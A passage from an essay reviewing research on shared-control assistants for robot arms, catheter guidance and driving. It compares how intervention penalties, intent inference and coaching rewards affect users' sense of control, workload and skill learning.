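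### Moving a command towards expert behaviour

*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works without a stated or inferred goal. As in IDA, a network learns to remove noise from expert actions. Here the network treats the person's command itself as a noisy expert action and removes the noise in a single step. A setting, α, determines how much noise the network assumes, and so how far it may move the command. Earlier diffusion methods take many steps and add new noise at each one, which can move the command towards an expert action that isn't the nearest.

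On simulated peg insertion, a pilot that sometimes acted at random succeeded in 24% of attempts alone, 28% with an older diffusion assistant and 72% with the new one. The older assistant did better in Lunar Lander with a slow pilot, at 93% compared with 80% for the new one. The new assistant took one or two milliseconds per action, while the older one took roughly 3 to 19.

Ten people then inserted real pegs with a robot arm, watching only through a side camera. They succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts alone and 50 of 60 with the assistant, and the average time fell from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds. The training data came from 180 demonstrations that two operators recorded in an hour.

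The participants and the people who recorded the demonstrations all wanted the peg in the hole, so the experiment shows that the assistant can correct clumsy movements, but not that it can accommodate an unusual aim. For example, if experts steer only +0.5 or −0.5, the network would push a user's deliberate 0.2 towards +0.5. Sun and colleagues recognise that an assistant trained on very consistent experts may reject safe but unconventional movements. Training on more varied behaviour could prevent this, but makes it harder to separate essential manoeuvres from harmless exploration. The researchers would like α to fall automatically when the user is competent.

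### When the assistant's own steering looks like evidence

An assistant that infers intent from the car's motion is partly observing the effect of its own steering. Suppose the driver wants +0.5 and hesitantly steers 0.1, but the assistant starts 60% sure that the driver wants −0.5. With λ = 0.2, the assistant adds −0.5 and the car steers −0.4. If the assistant attributes that motion to the driver, with β = 5, its confidence in the wrong target rises to 99%. If it considers only the driver's command, its confidence falls to 36%, and it switches to helping with the correct target. The one-step rule brings the car to −0.4 whether the driver steers 0.1 or 0.3, so in this case the motion contains no information about the driver.

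Javdani and colleagues identified this feedback in 2015: a robot could keep becoming more confident in goals it already favoured. To prevent this, they calculate the probability of each goal only from the user's inputs, given the state in which the user made them. A distance-based measure of confidence has a similar problem, because a robot can raise it just by moving towards the object it predicted.

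Using only the driver's commands doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers react to the assistant. If the assistant is already steering towards the target they want, they may stop steering. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people act as if they had no assistance, so it would treat the lack of steering as weak evidence for that target. Bobu and colleagues instead assume that the person knows what the robot is doing before adding to it. On that assumption, a driver who leaves the wheel alone while the car turns left probably wants to go left. But the driver may not have decided yet, and the command would be the same in either case.

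People can also follow the machine without noticing. Some participants in Dragan and Srinivasa's study copied the robot's movements while it was in full control, and thought it was matching theirs very well. The robot's prediction was correct more often under timid assistance, because people moved less precisely when the robot took over. Smaller interventions therefore give the assistant better evidence for its next inference, a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out. An intervention penalty can provide this benefit if it is heavy enough to keep corrections small while the goal is still unclear.

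Opposition is more informative than agreement. When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, found that people can also make their intentions clearer on purpose, although differences between their bodies and the robot's can make this harder. Bobu and colleagues' algorithm for corrections updates the objective only when the person pushes, so inaction never makes the robot more certain. When there is time, spoken commands like those in Assistron provide evidence unaffected by the robot's motion.

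## Does less intervention serve people better? Preference, workload and skill

Penalising an assistant for intervening assumes that the more it changes what people do, the more they lose. They may feel less in control, work harder to coordinate with it, or miss practice they will need when it isn't there. A single penalty can represent all these losses only if they all grow with the size of the intervention. Experiments suggest that people's sense of control falls roughly as intervention increases, but that their effort often doesn't rise with it and their learning is barely related to it.

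### Choosing less help than would be fastest

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* provides the most direct measurement of felt control. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm towards a small can while the researchers set the robot's share of the command to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% without telling them. Participants then rated how far the arm had obeyed them and how far they had caused its movements. As the robot's share rose, these ratings fell and the arm's path became shorter. Across 120 trials, felt control and path length had a correlation of 0.52, so people generally felt more in control when the arm took a longer path. However, even when the robot's share was high, some people got a nearly optimal path and still rated their control above the neutral midpoint.

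The researchers then told the same people that speed didn't matter and let them set the level of assistance with a dial. In 54% of the trials the average setting was near 50%, but the dial started there, so many people may have left it alone. About 20% of trials averaged close to full assistance, and fewer than 5% had none.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, choose how much a robot arm helped them. Participants asked aloud for more or less help, and an operator adjusted how confident the robot had to be before it joined in and how much of the control it could take. They had all already tried direct control and three preset levels of help, so they knew how the maximum felt.

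Each person chose a level of help for two reaching tasks, making 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, the chosen level made people measurably slower than maximum help would have. In 14, they had to switch joystick modes more often. Most choices therefore slowed people little or not at all, but Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were minimising something more complicated than time or effort. In the second task, the uninjured participants reduced the help and got slower, while the injured participants increased it and got faster. One penalty weight would not have suited both groups, although four injured participants are too few to show what injured users in general want.

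Preference and performance agreed for most participants in *SAPS*, which combines a person's joystick commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, the kind of network that Assistron uses. Fourteen people without disabilities tried direct control and three ways of sharing it, without knowing which was active. Under takeover, the person's command replaces the model's. The agreement rule gives the model more weight when the two commands point the same way. Workload runs from 0 to 100, and 13 of the 14 also used the real robot:

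| Control | Success, simulation | Success, real robot | Workload, simulation | Workload, real robot | Ranked first, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 | 0 |
| Half each | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 | 4 |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 | 3 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 | 6 |
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – | – |

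None of the earlier participants ranked direct control first on the real robot. The researchers then tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. Sharing control made him 15.5% faster on the real robot, with the same success rate. In simulation, it made him both faster and more successful. Yet he ranked direct control first in both settings.

Effort could explain his choice on the real robot, where he rated the workload of direct control at 27.5 and that of the three shared methods between 36.7 and 44.2. In simulation, though, he found takeover (25.0) and the agreement rule (28.3) easier than direct control (39.2) and still preferred to do without them, so effort can't explain his choice there. He is only one person, and he had no training with the shared methods, so he might have come to like them with practice. But *The Sense of Agency in Assistive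 Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* cites an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control with full automation over three weeks. Automation took much less effort, yet average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. Independence can also take a lot of time. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* quotes an expert user of a robot arm who said that picking up a piece of fruit and eating it could take 45 minutes.

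### Why the size of an intervention can mislead

Takeover would do badly under a penalty on the size of interventions, although it was the most successful and most popular method on the real robot. In *SAPS*, the model moves the robot by itself whenever the person lets go of the joystick, which was more than half the time on the real robot. The person's command is then zero, so all of that motion counts as intervention. But the model never changes the direction of a movement while the person is making it. Half-and-half control differs from takeover only when the person is steering, because it then gives the person's and the model's commands equal weight. One simulated task needed a long movement directly against the model's, and under half-and-half control, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm doesn't move.

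A designer could fix this by penalising the assistant only while the human is giving a command. That is easy to do with a joystick that springs back to the centre, but harder in a car, where a driver who holds the wheel straight may be choosing to go straight.

A study of doctors steering a wire through blood vessels gives more evidence that the kind of intervention matters. To remove a clot from the brain, a specialist threads a guidewire up from the groin and can only push it or rotate it from outside the body. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, built a plastic model of one patient's vessels and asked 11 doctors and two medical students to reach an artery in the neck, watching live X-ray images. They worked by hand, through a robot, and with an AI that shared control of the robot in several ways. The usability scores,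 out of 100, and the rankings come from the doctors:

| Mode | What the AI controls | Success | Usability | Doctors ranking it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Nothing | 100% | – | 0 |
| Direct robot control | Nothing | 95% | 74.8 | 0 |
| Advice on a screen | Nothing | 92–97% | 53.4 | 4 |
| AI pushes | Pushing only | 38% | 53.6 | 6 |
| AI rotates | Rotation only | 92–97% | 73.6 | 0 |
| Fixed handover | Everything on one stretch | 92% | 73.4, both handovers | 1, both handovers |
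| Operator's handover | Everything while the operator holds a button | 97% | as above | as above |
| AI alone | Everything | 23% | – | – |

The AI took over one of the two controls in each mode, either pushing the wire or rotating its tip, but the results differed greatly. When the AI pushed, it could drive the wire forward before the doctor had turned the tip, and it sometimes trapped the wire in the wrong branch. When it rotated, doctors could slow down or stop before a fork and wait until the tip pointed the right way. The person who controls forward motion can refuse what the assistant proposes, even if the assistant controls everything else. A penalty on the number of controls the assistant uses would be the same for both modes.

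The advice mode shows that an assistant can burden people without intervening. The AI changed none of the doctors' commands, so an intervention penalty would have been zero. But its advice consisted of small, rapid back-and-forth movements, which doctors had to follow on one display while watching the X-ray on another. Several doctors seem to have tried the advice and then given up on it. In the SoftNash experiment, too, less intervention did not always mean less effort.

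Letting the operator choose when the AI acted gave the best success rate of any robotic mode, but only slightly better than direct control: 97% against 95%, or 38 of 39 runs against 74 of 78 if the handover runs were split evenly between the two versions. The handover modes and direct control also did not differ significantly in time or wrong turns. Doctors often pressed the button at the start of the route or near a difficult fork they had failed to get past, and tended to release it when the AI chose the wrong branch. They could use the AI without doing worse, even though it failed in more than three-quarters of its runs alone. The study gives little evidence that the AI improved on what they could do with the robot alone, and eight of the 11 doctors still ranked working by hand first.

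### What people can do when the help stops

None of these studies measured whether help left people better or worse at the task afterwards. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in a driving simulator. The automation controlled the speed, so participants only steered. They drove eight runs without steering help, then 25 training runs, and after a ten-minute break another eight without help. One group trained without help. A second had full help, in which the steering wheel turned itself and cancelled whatever force the driver applied. For the third group, the help faded from full to none.

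The fading rule adjusted the help to each driver's progress. It reduced the help by up to 15 points after a driver scored more than 90 out of 100 on a run, and could raise it by up to 25 points after a lower score. A preset curve also lowered the help over time, so that even weak drivers had to manage with little help before training ended.

| Training | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
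| No help | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.6 |
| Full help | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

Drivers with full help scored about 95 by the end of training but only 63 without it, so their assisted scores were a poor measure of their own ability. The fading group did significantly better than both other groups and completed every test run. It also started six to ten points ahead. That difference was not statistically significant, but it means the group's final lead overstates how much more it improved than the others.

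The group that received no intervention and the group that received as much as possible learned equally well, while the group in between learned more. A penalty that only reduces intervention would move an assistant from full help towards no help, and on this evidence the driver would end up no more skilled.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, propose choosing where people practise. They estimate how much a learner could gain from practising in a given state as

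learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

Suppose a novice would score 95 alone and 97 with help on a straight, 40 and 90 in a tight bend, and 5 and 8 in a skid that neither the novice nor the assistant can recover from. The differences are 2, 50 and 3, so the bend is the best place to practise. The assistant looks a few steps ahead, picks the path with the best combination of learnability and task reward, and gives less help where learnability is high. If learnability is scaled from 0 to 1, a value of 0.75 reduces the assistant's weight from 0.8 to 0.2.

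An assistant with an intervention penalty leaves the driver alone on the straight and steps in at the bend, where help adds most. The driver therefore loses help in the places they have already mastered and still gets it where they have most to learn. A heavier penalty removes more of the help, but always starting with the places where practice is worth least.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their method with 30 people on a simulated race track and another 30 on parallel parking, with ten in each training group. Each racing participant drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with an ordinary blend that gave the expert 80% of the control. Drivers using the new method also had less than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone, and their steering became smoother and closer to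 an expert's. But lap times, which drivers had been asked to minimise, improved significantly more with unaided practice than with either kind of help.

In parking, the new method clearly beat blending mainly when people started from an angle they had not practised, where they improved more than seven times as much. That ratio could mislead, because if blending taught people almost nothing, even a small gain would look large by comparison. The experiments also don't separate the effect of choosing practice states from the effect of reducing help. Testing a blend that faded at the same rate, but did not steer people towards learnable states, would show which of the two mattered.

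### Rewarding an assistant for leaving someone more capable

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, put learning into the reward. Their coach helps a human pilot fly a simulated racing drone by averaging its commands with the pilot's. The pilot is rewarded for flying well with help, but the coach's objective is the "value of independence", the return the pilot could expect if all help stopped now. Because the coach isn't rewarded for the current lap, it may let the pilot fail if that teaches them something. Wang and colleagues call this a non-cooperative game, whereas an assistant trained on both task reward and learnability would be semi-cooperative.

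Calculating the value of independence at every step would require a separate simulation of the pilot flying alone, so the coach gets a simpler reward, θₜ − θₜ₋₁, the change in the pilot's skill. Over a session, these changes add up to final skill minus initial skill, so without discounting, the coach can't get more reward by letting skill drop and then restoring it.

The coach trains with simulated pilots, whose chance of improving after an attempt is roughly

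p × α_S + (1 − p) × α_F

where p is the chance of success, α_S the chance of learning from a success and α_F the chance of learning from a failure. Suppose a novice has α_S = 0.3 and α_F = 0.1. Help that raises p from 50% to 90% raises the chance of improving from 20% to 28%. For a skilled pilot with the two values reversed, the same help lowers it from 20% to 12%. The coach should therefore support beginners and step back later, but it learns this because the designers assumed that skilled pilots learn more from failure. Their proof that raising skill also raises the value of independence assumes that skill never falls during training, which leaves out the skill loss that critics of constant assistance worry about.

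Thirty-three people, mostly beginners, flew two laps alone, up to 15 laps with one of three coaches, and two more laps alone. They controlled only roll and yaw. One of the alternatives was a fading rule based on Shen and colleagues' work. The other changed the pilot's commands as little as possible while keeping the drone safe and on course, following the human-centred safety filter for racing. It is therefore close to a test of whether minimal intervention teaches people anything:

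| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for skill | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fading rule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

Only the group whose coach was rewarded for skill improved reliably on both measures. However, direct comparisons between the groups were not significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, and Wang and colleagues go too far when they treat these as support for the claim that their coach is better. Eleven people per group may have been too few to detect a difference. No group practised alone, so part of every improvement may have come from ordinary practice.

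Pilots also rated whether their coach had intervened too much, and the coach rewarded for skill scored better than the one designed to intervene minimally. The groups were small, so this is only a hint that people judge an intervention partly by whether it seems useful.

All three skill studies tested people in the same session as their training, so they can't show whether the gains last a week or whether months of assistance erode the skills of someone who was already good.

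### Is the penalty a usable stand-in?

A defender of the intervention penalty can accept most of this. The system can measure the size of a correction at every step, but it can't survey the driver that often. Correction size also tracks felt control reasonably well, as the comparison of racing safety filters showed, and most programmers preferred the less intrusive coding assistant. If the designer only wants to protect felt control, a penalty may be good enough.

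*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* proposes a similar stand-in, the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the robot takes. In the experiment, people who reported less control generally had larger angles. But the researchers changed both by raising the robot's share, so this doesn't show that people notice the angle itself. The angle also doesn't measure changes in strength. If a driver steers gently left and the car turns sharply left, the angle is zero.

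The theory behind the angle is that people feel in control when an action has the result they expected, which suggests measuring surprise instead. Power steering greatly changes the force on the wheels, but hardly anyone feels overruled by it. An assistant that makes large but predictable corrections might therefore reduce people's sense of control less than one that makes small corrections at odd moments. Penalizing surprise would require a model of what each person expects, which changes as they get used to the assistant.

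The case for less intervention is weakest for learning. An assistant can become less intrusive by every measure and still take over at the bends a driver needs to practise. Adjusting the penalty weight can't correct this, because the weight changes how much the assistant helps but not which help it gives up first.

### What a better reward would include

A reward that covered these losses separately could take the form

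R_A = r_task + alignment term − λ · override − μ · effort + κ · gain in unaided skill

Override would count only changes the assistant makes while the person is giving a command, so the assistant could carry on freely when the person lets go of the joystick. The measure of effort could include the force people apply, the time they spend steering and how often they switch modes. It would still miss the strain of following confusing advice, which shows up mainly in what people say afterwards.

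The last two terms often conflict. An assistant can reduce effort by doing the difficult parts, but those are frequently the parts that teach the most. People also want to weight the terms differently. Someone learning to race would presumably give κ a high value, while someone who uses a robot arm to eat may give much more weight to λ and μ.

Users could set some of these weights themselves, or do without them by using a button like the doctors'. This works best for effort and the feeling of control, which people can judge on the spot, but it demands attention. In the robot-arm study, people didn't touch the dial during two-thirds of the trials, and the researchers suspect that using it took too much thought. Skill is harder for users to judge, because a person who drives well with help may not know how much of the driving is their own. Designers therefore have the most reason to build in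 the term for skill.

To measure a person's skill without help, the assistant has to stop helping now and then. After every three coached laps, the drone coach includes one lap without help, and it updates its estimate of the pilot's skill from the time taken between gates. In a simulator, this only leads to a few simulated crashes. In a real car, the test would need a safe place or a safety filter that stays on while the rest of the assistance is off. With the filter on, the test would measure what the driver can do with the filter's help.

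How much present performance to give up also depends on how often the person will act alone. Suppose that leaving a driver to take one bend unaided makes today's lap a second slower and each later unaided lap 0.05 seconds faster. The driver makes up the lost second after 20 unaided laps. Stepping back is clearly worthwhile for a student who will race without the assistant, but a driver who will always have it gains nothing from the slower lap unless the assistant fails or the driver values the skill for its own sake.
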